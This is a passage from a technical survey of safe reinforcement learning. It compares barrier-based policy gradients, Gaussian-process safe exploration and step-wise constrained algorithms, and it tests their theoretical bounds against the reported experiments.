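In the third case, the learner searches for a safe policy in the same way as CV-OPS. The learner may violate the budget in every round of the search, but every later policy is safe. The search's length grows like 1/ρ², whereas the bound for CV-OPS grows like 1/ρ⁴, so the fourth power in that bound was an artefact of the proof. The tolerance ε does not affect the length of the first phase in any of the three cases.

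A variant called PF-CSTRL explores once, without the user's weights, and can then compute a safe policy for any weights from the same data. Like SWEET, it explores by seeking out uncertainty, but its bound is much larger, of order H¹²S⁴A/(d⁴ε²). For the streaming problem with one reward, a margin of 4 and a tolerance of 0.5, this is about 6 × 10¹⁵ episodes, compared with 56 million for SWEET. Since the two algorithms explore in similar ways, most of this difference probably comes from a looser analysis of PF-CSTRL. PF-CSTRL also requires the constraint to stay fixed after exploration, while SWEET allows it to change, but PF-CSTRL can enforce separate limits on the mean cost of individual steps.

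## How are batch size, step size and barrier weight chosen in policy-gradient methods?

Policy-gradient methods describe a policy by adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and run the policy to estimate which change in θ would raise the reward fastest. Unlike most of the learning algorithms in the earlier sections, they don't need to count visits to every state or rely on a linear description of the system. The user has to choose how many runs to collect before each update (the batch size) and how far to move θ (the step size). Log-barrier methods, which keep the policy safe during training, also need a barrier weight η.

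### The log barrier

Write R(θ) for the policy's expected reward, C(θ) for its expected cost and G(θ) = τ − C(θ) for its slack, the part of the budget it leaves unused. A log-barrier method maximises

R(θ) + η·ln G(θ).

The logarithm falls without limit as the slack approaches zero, so a policy near the boundary scores badly however much reward it earns. With several constraints, each has its own logarithm. The gradient for one constraint is

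∇R − (η/G)·∇C.

This is the gradient of a Lagrangian in which the cost has multiplier η/G. In a primal-dual method, the multiplier is a separate variable that lags behind the policy and makes it oscillate. Here the multiplier depends only on the current slack, so it rises as soon as the slack shrinks.

The correct Lagrange multiplier for the device with a budget of 5 is 1, so the method settles where η/G = 1, which means the slack G equals η. With η = 0.5, the device has a cost of 4.5 and a reward of 4.5. In general, the final slack is η/λ, where λ is the multiplier at the point where the method settles.

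The reward lost is at most η for each constraint. Mixing a small share of the best safe policy into the policy that maximises the barrier objective changes the reward at a rate equal to the reward gap between the two policies. It changes each constraint's barrier term at the rate η(G⋆ − G)/G, where G⋆ is the slack of the best safe policy and G is the slack of the maximising policy. This rate is never below −η. The total rate cannot be positive at a maximum, so the reward gap is at most η per constraint.

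A user can set the barrier weight η directly from the tolerance ε. It is harder to choose a fixed amount by which to tighten the budget, because the resulting loss of reward depends on the Slater margin ρ, which is usually unknown. A barrier adjusts the slack automatically, so if a unit of budget is worth a lot of reward, the policy moves closer to the boundary, where the learner has to measure the slack more precisely.

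### How LB-SGD limits each step

Even with a barrier, one large update can jump across the boundary. Suppose the device's parameter θ is the log-odds of fast mode, so the share of fast steps is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At p = 0.3 the slack is 2, and with η = 0.5 the barrier gradient is 1.575. A step size of 1 would raise p to 0.67 and the expected cost to 6.7, above the limit.

LB-SGD, which Usmanova and colleagues developed for general optimisation problems, chooses a new step size for each update. Ni and Kamgarpour adapt it to CMDPs.

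1. The learner runs the current policy n times for H steps each. From these runs it estimates the reward, the slack and their gradients.
2. It subtracts the possible sampling and truncation errors from the estimated slack. The result, u, is a lower confidence bound on the true slack.
3. It computes the barrier gradient from the estimates. If the length g of this gradient is at most η/2, it stops and returns the current policy.
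4. It computes b, an upper confidence bound on how fast the slack changes per unit of distance in the direction of the gradient.
5. It multiplies the gradient by the step size and adds the result to θ.

For one constraint, the step size is the smaller of

1/(M + 10Mη/u + 8ηb²/u²) and u/((√(Mu) + 2b)·g),

where M bounds how quickly the gradients of reward and slack can change as θ changes.

The formula on the right keeps the update safe. Moving θ by a distance x changes the slack by at most bx + Mx²/2. The formula limits x to u/(√(Mu) + 2b), so an update uses up at most u/2, which is half of the slack that the learner has certified.

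If the gradient estimate is accurate enough, a step of the size given by the formula on the left always increases the barrier objective. The objective curves more sharply near the boundary, so a gradient measured at one point is accurate only over a short distance. The formula's denominator bounds this curvature over the region the update can reach.

For the device, M is about 1. If the learner knew the slack and the gradient exactly, the step size at a slack of 2 would be 0.126, and the update would reduce the slack to 1.57. At a slack of 0.1, the step size would be 0.0004, and the barrier would raise the slack to about 0.11.

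A small batch slows learning because the learner can certify less slack, and the same formulas then give a smaller step size. If the learner could certify a slack of only 1 when the true slack was 2, the step size would fall from 0.126 to 0.042. The update would still be safe as long as the confidence bounds held.

### What the proof assumes

Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee rests on five assumptions.

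- The user knows a starting policy with positive slack in every constraint.
- Small changes in θ change the logarithms of the action probabilities smoothly.
- Near the boundary there is always a way back. Whenever some slacks are below a threshold ν, one direction in parameter space raises all of them at a rate of at least ℓ.
- The policy stays random enough that changes in θ keep having a noticeable effect on its actions. A constant μ measures this effect, and it must stay above zero.
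- The family of policies is rich enough to come close to the best safe policy. Any remaining error adds to the reward loss.

The assumption about a way back matters most for safety. Without it, two constraints can form a narrow corner in which moving away from one boundary means moving towards the other. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example in which the barrier leads to a point whose smallest slack is 162η³, or about 0.00016 for η = 0.01. Without the assumption, they can in general prove only that the slack stays above a number that shrinks exponentially in 1/η. The batch size then grows like e^(4/η), which for η = 0.1 is about 2 × 10¹⁷ runs per update, ignoring constant factors.

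The assumption can fail even with a single constraint, although the paper states that it holds trivially in that case. Suppose the device has a medium mode that costs 0.5 per step, so that always using it costs exactly 5. A softmax policy that almost always chooses medium mode has almost no slack, and small changes in θ hardly affect its cost because it is nearly deterministic. No positive ℓ works for all such policies. Restricting θ to a bounded range avoids the problem, because every policy then keeps some randomness.

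The randomness assumption conflicts with learning an optimal policy. With one constraint, at least one optimal safe policy is deterministic in all but at most one state. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that μ approaches zero as softmax policies become deterministic. Their bound on the reward loss contains the term η/μ, so it weakens as the policy approaches such an optimal policy.

### Why the sample count grows like ε⁻⁶

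For m constraints, the theorem prescribes these settings, up to constant factors:

- η of order ε, and no larger than ν;
- n = ln(1/δ)/((1−γ)^(6+8m)·ℓ^(4m)·η⁴) runs per update;
- H proportional to ln(1/(ℓη)).

With these settings, every slack stays above cη in all T updates, except with a probability of at most mTδ. The constant is

c = (ℓ(1−γ)²/(4K(1 + 4m/3)))^m,

where K bounds how fast the logarithm of an action probability can change with θ.

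The fourth power of η in the batch size comes from dividing by the estimated slack. An error e in the estimated slack G changes the coefficient η/G by about ηe/G², which is about e/η when the slack is of order η. The stopping rule checks for a gradient of length η/2, so the error in the gradient must be smaller than that, which requires e to be of order η². Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n with n runs, so n must grow like 1/η⁴. For a fixed η and accuracy, the batch size given by the formula falls with the fourth power of the slack, so doubling the slack divides it by 16.

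Each update is only guaranteed to close a fraction of order η² of the remaining reward gap, so the number of updates grows as 1/η², up to a logarithmic factor. Multiplying this by the number of runs per update gives a total of order ε⁻⁶ runs.

Ni and Kamgarpour compare LB-SGD, which needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples, with C-NPG-PDA, a 2023 policy-gradient algorithm that needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ but satisfies the constraints only on average over training. Halving the tolerance ε therefore takes 64 times as many samples with LB-SGD and 16 times as many with C-NPG-PDA. They attribute the difference to safe exploration but leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could reduce it. Safe exploration can scale better in tabular problems, where SWEET needs a number of episodes that grows only as ε⁻².

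### What the formulas give in numbers

Take γ = 0.99, one constraint and a failure chance of 0.001 for each estimate. Each step contributes between −1 and 1 to the constraint, so a discounted total lies between −100 and 100. With n runs, the sampling error in the slack is at most

100·√(2·ln(2/0.001)/n).

Measuring the slack to within 1 therefore takes about 152,000 runs, and measuring it to within 0.1 takes about 15 million. If the failure chance of 0.001 has to cover 1,000 updates together, measuring the slack to within 1 takes about 290,000 runs per update.

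These numbers allow for the most variable totals possible. If the discounted total had a standard deviation of 5, about 270 runs would be enough to measure the slack to within 1 under the usual normal approximation. The approximation does not guarantee this accuracy, because a rare, very costly event might not occur in 270 runs.

The full theorem demands much more. With η = 1 and the remaining constants set to 1, it gives the following.

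| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant c in the slack floor | 0.00001 |
| Horizon H | about 3,900 steps |
| Batch size n | about 10³⁵ runs per update |
| Smallest step size the proof allows for | about 10⁻¹⁹ |

The horizon would be manageable, but the batch is too large to run. It is this large mainly because of the slack floor, a worst case that the policy may never approach. If the slack never fell below η, the same accuracy requirement would give about 7 × 10¹⁵ runs. That number is still large mainly because of the general bound on how fast the slack can change with θ, which is 10,000 per unit here. Adding constraints makes the floor much lower, because the number of constraints, m, is an exponent in c. With three constraints, c is about 10⁻¹⁶.

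The formulas are still useful for scaling a setup that already works. For example, halving η takes about 16 times as many runs per update and four times as many updates. They also show that the slack needs a more precise estimate than the gradients. But a user couldn't use them to choose a starting batch size even if the constants were smaller, because ℓ, ν and μ describe all the policies the learner might visit and can't be measured before training.

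### The gridworld comparison

In their experiment, Ni and Kamgarpour used practical settings instead. The agent crosses a 6 × 6 grid to a rewarded cell, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9. Two areas of the grid each carry a penalty of 10 per visit, and the expected discounted penalty from each area may not exceed 2. The discount factor is 0.7, so the effective horizon is only 3.3 steps.

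The experiments used a barrier weight η of 0.01 to keep the final policy close to optimal. The batch size was chosen by measuring the error of the barrier gradient at several distances from the boundary, with 100 to 3,000 runs. Small batches gave noisy gradients and unnecessarily small steps near the boundary, so each update used 3,000 runs.

LB-SGD was compared with two other algorithms, IPO and RPG-PD. IPO uses the same barrier as LB-SGD but with a fixed step size, which was set to 0.5, 1 or 1.5. RPG-PD is a damped primal-dual method that guarantees safety only for its last policy. It was tuned using exact knowledge of the problem, its constraints were tightened by 0.1, and each update used 800 runs.

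All three algorithms stayed safe over ten repetitions, but IPO and RPG-PD needed carefully chosen step sizes. With a good step size, IPO learned faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best reward, because LB-SGD takes more cautious steps. After 4,000 updates, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the constraint boundary and RPG-PD about 0.5. Ni and Kamgarpour conclude that LB-SGD uses samples more efficiently than RPG-PD, in line with theoretical sample counts of ε⁻⁶ for LB-SGD and ε⁻¹⁴ for RPG-PD. But LB-SGD used nearly four times as many runs per update, so comparing the two after equal numbers of updates is weak evidence for this conclusion.

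The experiment does not test the theorem's safety guarantee. With 3,000 runs and a failure chance of 0.001, the worst-case error in the slack is about 1.2 in this problem. A learner using this error bound could not certify a slack of 0.02, so the experiment must have used much narrower bounds. Ni and Kamgarpour also acknowledge that any of the three algorithms can occasionally produce an unsafe policy. When that happened, they went back to an earlier policy and continued with more runs and smaller steps. This is sensible in a simulator, but on a real system the unsafe policy would already have run.

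### Learning from human judgments

LB-SGD needs a numerical reward and cost for every step, whereas ZO-LBPG, the algorithm by Chen and colleagues, uses only yes-or-no judgments from people. Evaluators compare two responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and judge whether a single response is harmless enough. The algorithm assumes a fixed relation between the responses' scores and the evaluators' answers. In the common Bradley–Terry model, a response whose score is higher by 1 wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, so if 73 per cent of evaluators prefer one response, the algorithm infers that its score is higher by about 1.

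ZO-LBPG estimates a gradient by shifting θ slightly in many random directions and having evaluators compare each shifted policy's response with one from the current policy. People read these responses, so the shifted policies have to be safe too.

The limit on the shift follows from the slack floor. If every policy in the sequence has a slack of at least cη, and the slack changes by at most L per unit of distance, then a shift of at most cη/(2L) leaves a slack of at least cη/2. For the device, L is 2.5 per unit of log-odds, so a shift of 0.02 reduces a slack of 0.1 by at most half.

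Small shifts are safe but make the gradient harder to measure. The algorithm divides the measured difference by the size of the shift, so with a shift of 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 0.5 in the slope. Chen and colleagues reduce this noise by using the same random numbers for both policies in a pair. The two runs are then identical until the policies first choose different actions, which they rarely do when the shift is small.

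They also draw a new direction for every pair, whereas earlier methods used one direction for all the pairs in an update. With a single direction, adding pairs gives a more precise slope in that direction but no information about the others, which is not enough to certify that an update is safe.

ZO-LBPG uses LB-SGD's step-size and stopping rules, but its multiplier η/u uses a lower confidence bound u on the slack instead of the estimated slack. On the device it would settle where u = η, so the true slack would be about η plus the width of the confidence interval. Setting η far below that width gains little reward, so the user needs a larger batch to narrow the interval instead.

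The table shows how the theorem's settings grow with the tolerance ε and the number of parameters k, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Growth |
|---|---|
| Updates | ε⁻² |
| Runs per update to measure the slack | ε⁻⁴ |
| Judgments for each of these runs | ε⁻² |
| Pairs per update to measure the gradient | k³ε⁻³ |
| Judgments for each pair | k²ε⁻² |

The totals are of order ε⁻⁶ + k³ε⁻⁵ runs and ε⁻⁸ + k⁵ε⁻⁷ judgments. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the terms with the highest power of 1/ε do not depend on k, but the other terms are larger for realistic tolerances. With eight parameters (k = 8) and ε = 0.1, measuring the slack takes 10⁸ judgments and measuring the gradient about 3 × 10¹¹. The slack term exceeds the gradient term only when ε is below 0.00003.

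### ZO-LBPG in experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested ZO-LBPG on the six-state, three-constraint problem where two thirds of the primal-dual method's policies were unsafe. Both methods started from a safe policy whose reward was 1.44 below the best safe reward, and ran for 2,000 updates with ten random seeds. The low-noise setting used four times as many pairs and eight times as many evaluators per question as the high-noise setting.

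| Method | Noise | Smallest slack of any shifted policy | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | low | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | high | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | low | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | high | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG never violated a constraint, but it closed only 60 per cent of the initial reward gap with low noise and 35 per cent with high noise. The primal-dual method closed 94 and 87 per cent. Better gradient estimates recovered some of the reward. In the low-noise setting, doubling the number of pairs reduced ZO-LBPG's gap from 0.58 to 0.48, while using independent random numbers within each pair increased it to 0.65. Neither change caused a violation. Tuning the step size did not make the primal-dual method safe, as 33 to 83 per cent of its policies were unsafe at every value Chen and colleagues tried.

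Another experiment used ZO-LBPG to tune a language model with 3 billion parameters, freezing everything except eight parameters in a small added component. Two other models scored the responses, and the experiment simulated human judgments from those scores. Over 300 updates and three seeds, ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, or 2.86 counting only its safe policies. Training for helpfulness alone reached 3.52 but violated the harmlessness constraint.

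ZO-LBPG's slack fell from 0.89 to about 0.17, although η was only 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining distance to the width of the confidence interval, as the device calculation suggests.

The evidence for safety is weaker in this experiment. The smallest estimated slack was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation is possible. For the shifted policies, Chen and colleagues checked only the average slack in each update, so some individual policies may have been unsafe.

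Neither experiment used the settings that the theorem requires. In the six-state problem, the shifts were at least 0.05, whereas the theorem would allow only about 3 × 10⁻¹² if its unknown constants were 1. The confidence widths came from measured standard errors instead of worst-case bounds. With δ = 0.05 per update and 2,000 updates, the theorem's bound on the total failure probability is 100, so it guarantees nothing over a whole run. Lowering δ to 0.000025 would reduce the bound to 5 per cent and increase the widths by only about 50 per cent.

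Even with these practical settings, ZO-LBPG needs more feedback than people could provide. Each language-model run used about 157 million simulated judgments to tune eight numbers.

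## How are the parameters set when every state or step must be safe?

A budget on expected total cost can still let a rover drive onto a slope steep enough to wreck it. Some methods therefore require that the agent be able to return from any state it visits. Others certify each state as safe before the agent enters it, or limit the cost of every step. Depending on the method, the user must choose how likely a return has to be, or how quickly safety can change between nearby states.

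### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel require that a recalled agent can return home with probability at least δ. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ after each step. They set γ = 0.999 for a simulated Mars rover, so the recall comes after 1,000 steps on average. The agent knows only a probability for each possible map, and a single return policy has to work across all of them.

Their proof that this problem is NP-hard uses a route home through a row of gates. Each gate opens if at least one of three facts about the environment holds, and a fact that opens one gate may keep another shut. Deciding whether a safe policy exists then means deciding whether some combination of facts opens every gate, which is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

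Averaging the possible maps into one model can understate the risk. In one grid world, the way home leads over an unseen square with five equally likely heights, one of which is too high to climb. The square's height is fixed, so the true chance of getting home is 0.8 no matter how often the agent tries. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying gets home almost surely.

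The stricter problem that Moldovan and Abbeel solve keeps the averaged model but charges a penalty for uncertainty. For a move that succeeds on a share p of the possible maps, the penalty is 2p(1 − p) per attempt, or 0.32 here. The certified chance v of getting home then satisfies

v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v,

so v = 0.6. The penalty doubles the estimated risk of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. The result is still safe, but a user who would accept the true risk has to set δ to 0.6 to allow the move.

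The algorithm first computes the best return policy and a lower bound on that policy's chance of success from every state. It then solves a CMDP that maximises exploration while keeping the expected value of this bound at recall at or above δ. The table shows results after 15,000 steps for a simulated rover on 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in the map's uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
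|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. With δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible. The level δ applies to each plan separately. The algorithm replans after every step, with the rover's current position as home, so δ does not limit the risk of the whole run.

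### Certifying states from nearby measurements

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine the way home with a test of each state. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where every action leads, and no action has a random result. What it does not know is the safety value g(s) of each state, which it can only measure with noise. The settings are:

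- the safety threshold h, the lowest value of g that counts as safe;
- the confidence multiplier, which sets how cautiously the algorithm reads its estimates;
- the Lipschitz constant L, the most that g can change per unit of distance;
- the accuracy ε at which exploration stops.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes similar states have similar values. It turns the measurements into a prediction and a standard deviation for every state. The prediction minus the multiplier times the standard deviation is a lower bound l(s) on the safety value. SafeMDP starts from a few states that the user knows to be safe and repeats these steps.

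1. It certifies a state s if some state s′ that it has already accepted satisfies l(s′) − L·(distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.
2. It accepts a certified state only if the agent can reach it in one step from an accepted state and can get back through certified states.
3. It looks for expanders, accepted states where a favourable measurement could certify something new.
4. It sends the agent to the most uncertain expander by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement there.
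5. It stops when the confidence interval of every expander is at most ε wide.

Suppose the lower bound at a state is 1.0 and the threshold is 0.2, which leaves a margin of 0.8. If L = 0.4, the state certifies all states within a distance of 2, but if L = 0.8, it certifies only those within a distance of 1.

Setting L too low can lead SafeMDP to certify unsafe states, while setting it too high can stop exploration. If the user sets L to 0.4 when the true constant is 0.8, a state at distance 2 could have a safety value of 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and SafeMDP would still certify it. If the user sets L to 0.9 on a grid whose neighbouring states are 1 apart, the same measurement certifies no neighbours and exploration stops. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022) avoids the problem in its experiments by computing L from the test functions, and warns that users without this information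 could see more violations or a search that gets stuck.

The accuracy ε has a milder effect. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and finds every state that a learner could safely reach if it knew the safety values to within ε. With a true value of 1.0, L = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, this guarantee extends to a distance of 1.5 instead of 2. SafeMDP finds more states with a smaller ε, but halving ε at least quadruples the bound on the number of measurements.

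In a simulation on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that did not check whether the rover could return got stuck, and one that checked only this eventually tried an unsafe slope. Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but explored little. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the simulation used a threshold of 25 degrees, leaving a margin of about 11 centimetres of height per one-metre step.

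The experiment provides less evidence for the guarantee, because SafeMDP certified states from the Gaussian process alone, with a much smaller multiplier than the theorem requires, and used L only to choose expanders. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the model to the terrain to get both safety and useful exploration, which a rover on unknown ground could not do beforehand.

### When to stop exploring and start earning

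SafeMDP maps the safe region without regard to reward. SNO-MDP, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020), first expands the certified region as SafeMDP does, then looks for the most rewarding policy inside it.

The first phase can waste time on states that no good policy would visit, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping it early. It assigns the lowest plausible reward to every certified state and the highest to every uncertified state that might be safe. If the best policy for these rewards still stays inside the certified region, the first phase can stop, because expanding the region further would not lead to a better policy. Stopping early does not affect safety, because the agent never enters an uncertified state in either phase.

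On a simulated 40 by 30 Martian grid, SNO-MDP earned 49 per cent of the reward an agent with full knowledge would earn, and SafeMDP earned 34 per cent. Early stopping raised SNO-MDP's share to 78 per cent. A variant that also weighs how likely each uncertified state is to be safe reached 81 per cent, but there is no proof that its final policy is nearly optimal. None of the algorithms took an unsafe action.

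### CoLSAFE-MDP: averaging nearby measurements

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a burden for a rover's small computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSAFE-MDP, which keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but estimates each state's safety and reward by a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ. A new measurement changes only a few running totals, so each update takes constant time.

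The simplest version weights all these measurements equally. With N of them, noise of size σ and |S| states, the average is within

Lλ + (σ/N)·√(1 + N)·√(2·ln(2|S|·√(1 + N)/δ))

of the true value, for all states and times together, with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term covers noise and shrinks as data accumulate. The first term never shrinks, because the average includes other places, where the true value may differ by up to Lλ.

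Murali and colleagues' synthetic test has 400 states, L = 0.08, σ = 0.04, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. After ten measurements the error bound is 0.142, so a state's average must be about 0.22 above the threshold before it can be used to certify another state at distance 1. The bound stays above 0.08 no matter how many measurements follow.

The user chooses a margin β above this floor, and the first phase ends when every certified state's confidence interval is at most 2β wide. This takes at most D·|S|·N moves, where D is the largest shortest-path distance between any two certified states and N is the number of measurements needed to bring the error bound down to β. The final policy loses at most 2β/(1 − γ) in discounted reward. The table applies these formulas to the synthetic test, with γ = 0.99 and D = 38, the distance between opposite corners of the 20 by 20 grid. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,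 the largest possible discounted total is 100.

| Margin β | Measurements N | Most moves | Most reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 11 | 170,000 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 97 | 1.5 million | 20 |
| 0.09 | 407 | 6.2 million | 18 |

No amount of data brings the last column below 16. A smaller λ would lower this limit, but fewer measurements would count towards each state. The bound on moves is pessimistic because it assumes that each state needs its own N measurements, ignoring that states can share them.

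On simulated Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP with early stopping. Its second phase took 35 seconds, while SNO-MDP's took 76. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and SNO-MDP had one, although Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's published settings to make it work. They acknowledge that their method needs more measurements, so it suits a robot that can move easily but has little computing power.

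The claim that CoLSAFE-MDP certifies nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP is harder to accept. The reported counts are 1,979 and 674, but a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and a sixth of those are unsafe. SNO-MDP also deliberately stops expanding the safe region when a larger one would not raise the reward, so its smaller count need not be a weakness.

### The gap between the proved multiplier and the one people use

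The confidence multiplier decides whether the guarantees based on Gaussian processes hold at all. Turchetta and colleagues prove safety for a multiplier of

√(2B + 300·I·ln³(t/δ)),

where t is the number of measurements, I is the most information that t measurements could provide, and B limits how sharply the safety function can vary. With t = 100, δ = 0.01 and B = I = 1, this is about 480 standard deviations. Their experiment uses √2, or about 1.4. Even if the Gaussian process describes the terrain perfectly, a state that only just passes with this multiplier has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe.

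With the same numbers and noise of size 1, a later formula gives a much smaller value, about 4.6. Wachi and Sui base their proof on this formula but take its square root, about 2.2, which the theorem they cite does not allow. In their experiments, they too use √2.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined how such guesses affect the safety of SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm that SafeMDP extends. SafeOpt tunes the inputs of an unknown function and has no states to travel between. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proved multiplier with a guess, usually 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one random function with a valid Lipschitz constant.

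| Multiplier | Runs with an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| guessed value of 2 | 2,862 |
| proved formula with the true B | 0 |
| proved formula with B too small | 1,338 |

A failure probability of 1 per cent would allow about 100 unsafe runs. The last row is more awkward, because it shows that the right formula does not help a user who has the wrong B. B is the function's norm in a mathematical space that the Gaussian process defines. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express this norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit. Choosing a very large B does not solve this, because the intervals may become so wide that exploration never starts.

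Turchetta and colleagues had already explained that they used a small multiplier to show that less cautious settings can work, and because they aimed for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole run. Fiedler and colleagues accept that guessed values have worked in practice, but they object that SafeOpt is meant for systems where no failure is acceptable, so users cannot find a good guess by trial and error. If a few crashes do no lasting harm, as with some robots, they recommend algorithms designed for that case.

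Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety test. It certifies an input as safe if a nearby measurement, minus a known limit E on the noise, minus L times the distance to that measurement, is at or above the threshold. With a measurement of 1.0, E = 0.1, L = 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2, it certifies every input within a distance of 1.75. If E and L are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe input, whatever the multiplier. The multiplier then affects only which safe input it tries next, so the user can tune it freely, even during a run. LoSBO performed well in experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it explores everything it could, and they suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

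Without B, the safety guarantee depends on L instead, and a wrong L is as harmful as a wrong B. L has the advantage that an engineer can often say how steeply a quantity could change, whereas nobody has an intuition for the norm that B bounds. Murali and colleagues, whose method also avoids B, suggest that L is easier to estimate from data, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that every measurement used for the estimate must already be safe. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), suggests deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation.

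### Safe subgraphs

The certification methods above rely on knowing where each action leads. If transitions are random and unknown, an action with a low immediate cost may lead to a state where every action is too costly. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) handles this by working backwards from the end of the episode. The symbol ξ denotes the highest mean cost allowed for a single action.

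- After the last step, every state is safe.
- An action is safe if its mean cost is at most ξ and every state it can lead to is safe.
- A state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

The safe states and actions form the safe subgraph. The rule excludes any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an unsafe state. It also applies to each action separately, so any threshold below 1 again rules out the device's fast mode, even if a coin toss decides whether to use it.

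The SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration) algorithm assumes that a safe policy exists but does not need to be given one, so it has to find out which actions are unsafe by trying them. Before each episode, it does the following.

1. It estimates each action's cost at the low end of a confidence interval of half-width √(2Z/n), where n is the number of tries and Z = ln(32S²AHK/δ).
2. It builds a candidate subgraph by the backward rule, using these low costs and only the next states it has already seen. With high probability, this keeps every safe action.
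3. It plans for the highest optimistic reward within the candidate subgraph, with a smaller bonus where rewards and outcomes have varied little.

The cost intervals ignore the observed variation on purpose. An action that is occasionally very costly looks perfectly steady until the first bad outcome.

### How much violation SVAE allows

Over K episodes, SVAE's positive violation, counted step by step, is at most of order

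H√(SAK) + S²AH².

If every cost above ξ exceeds it by at least Δ, the first term becomes SAH/Δ, and the total hardly grows with K.

The regret bound is of order

√(SAH·V) + S√(AH³·min(K, C)) + S²AH².

V is the smaller of two numbers: the random variation SVAE encounters before the first unsafe action of each episode, added up over all episodes, and K times the largest variance of any safe policy's return. C measures how hard the unsafe actions are to recognise. An action whose cost exceeds ξ by Δ adds 1/Δ² to C. If an action is unsafe only because it may lead to an unsafe state, SVAE has to reach that state often enough to rule out all the actions there, so the difficulty of ruling them out is divided by the probability of reaching the state. Zuo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid either source of regret, although their bound for the second is H√S times the unavoidable amount.

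One experiment isolates the effect of C. A safe action earns 0.4. Another earns 0.5 but leads with probability p to a bad state, where both actions exceed the threshold by 0.2. For p = 0.2, C is 2/(0.2 × 0.2²) = 250. SVAE tried the second action 117 times before permanently excluding it when p was 0.4, and 932 times when p was 0.05. It visited the bad state about 46 times in each case, so the total violation stayed at 9.3. Reducing the excess from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number of visits from 26 to 214 and the total violation from 7.8 to 21.4. A less likely bad state therefore takes longer to detect but doesn't increase the total violation, while a smaller excess does increase it because SVAE needs more visits to detect it.

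The backward rule greatly reduced total violation in a five-step problem with a dead end three moves ahead. SVAE stopped entering that branch as soon as it had ruled out both actions at the dead end, and its total violation was 12. A version that excluded only the costly actions themselves kept returning to the branch and accumulated 1,994.

Adapting to variance mattered much less in the experiment designed to test it. Zuo and colleagues changed the costs but kept the rewards and transitions fixed, so that the safe random action led to two equal rewards in one case and to rewards of 0.1 or 0.7 in another. A constraint can thus make rewards easier to learn by removing the most variable options. But versions of SVAE with fixed bonuses made, on average, fewer than six additional poor choices in 10,000 episodes.

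In a larger test, the agent crossed a 5 by 5 grid in episodes of 20 steps, and some moves had costs above the threshold. Over 10,000 episodes, SVAE's total violation was 1,426, compared with 1,546 for SUCBVI, an earlier algorithm with the same safety filter. SVAE's regret, calculated without letting episodes offset one another, was 45 per cent lower. Its violation per episode fell from 0.38 in the first 500 episodes to 0.05 in the last 500. Even then, it sometimes used unsafe moves, so its average reward was slightly above that of the best safe policy.

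The proved bound is uninformative for a run of this length. With 25 states and 4 actions, the term S²AH² alone is a million, but the violation cannot exceed 80,000 because costs are at most 1 and the threshold is 0.6.

The experiments also used narrower cost intervals than the theorem requires, at 30 per cent of the proved width on the grid and 17 per cent in the smaller problems. In the experiment with the rare bad state, the full width would require about 2,000 visits to that state instead of 46. For p = 0.05, that means trying the second action about 40,000 times, four times the number of episodes in the run. For the grid, Zuo and colleagues chose the scaling on separate practice environments and rejected any setting that excluded a truly safe action. This check relied on the true costs, which a user of a real system would not know.

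## Which guarantees survive with neural-network policies?

A robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings usually needs a neural network to choose its actions. Guarantees based on visit counts or exact linear features do not apply here, but some methods keep part of the theory by limiting how far each update can change the policy, or by having a known safe policy take over when the budget runs low.

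### Constrained policy optimization

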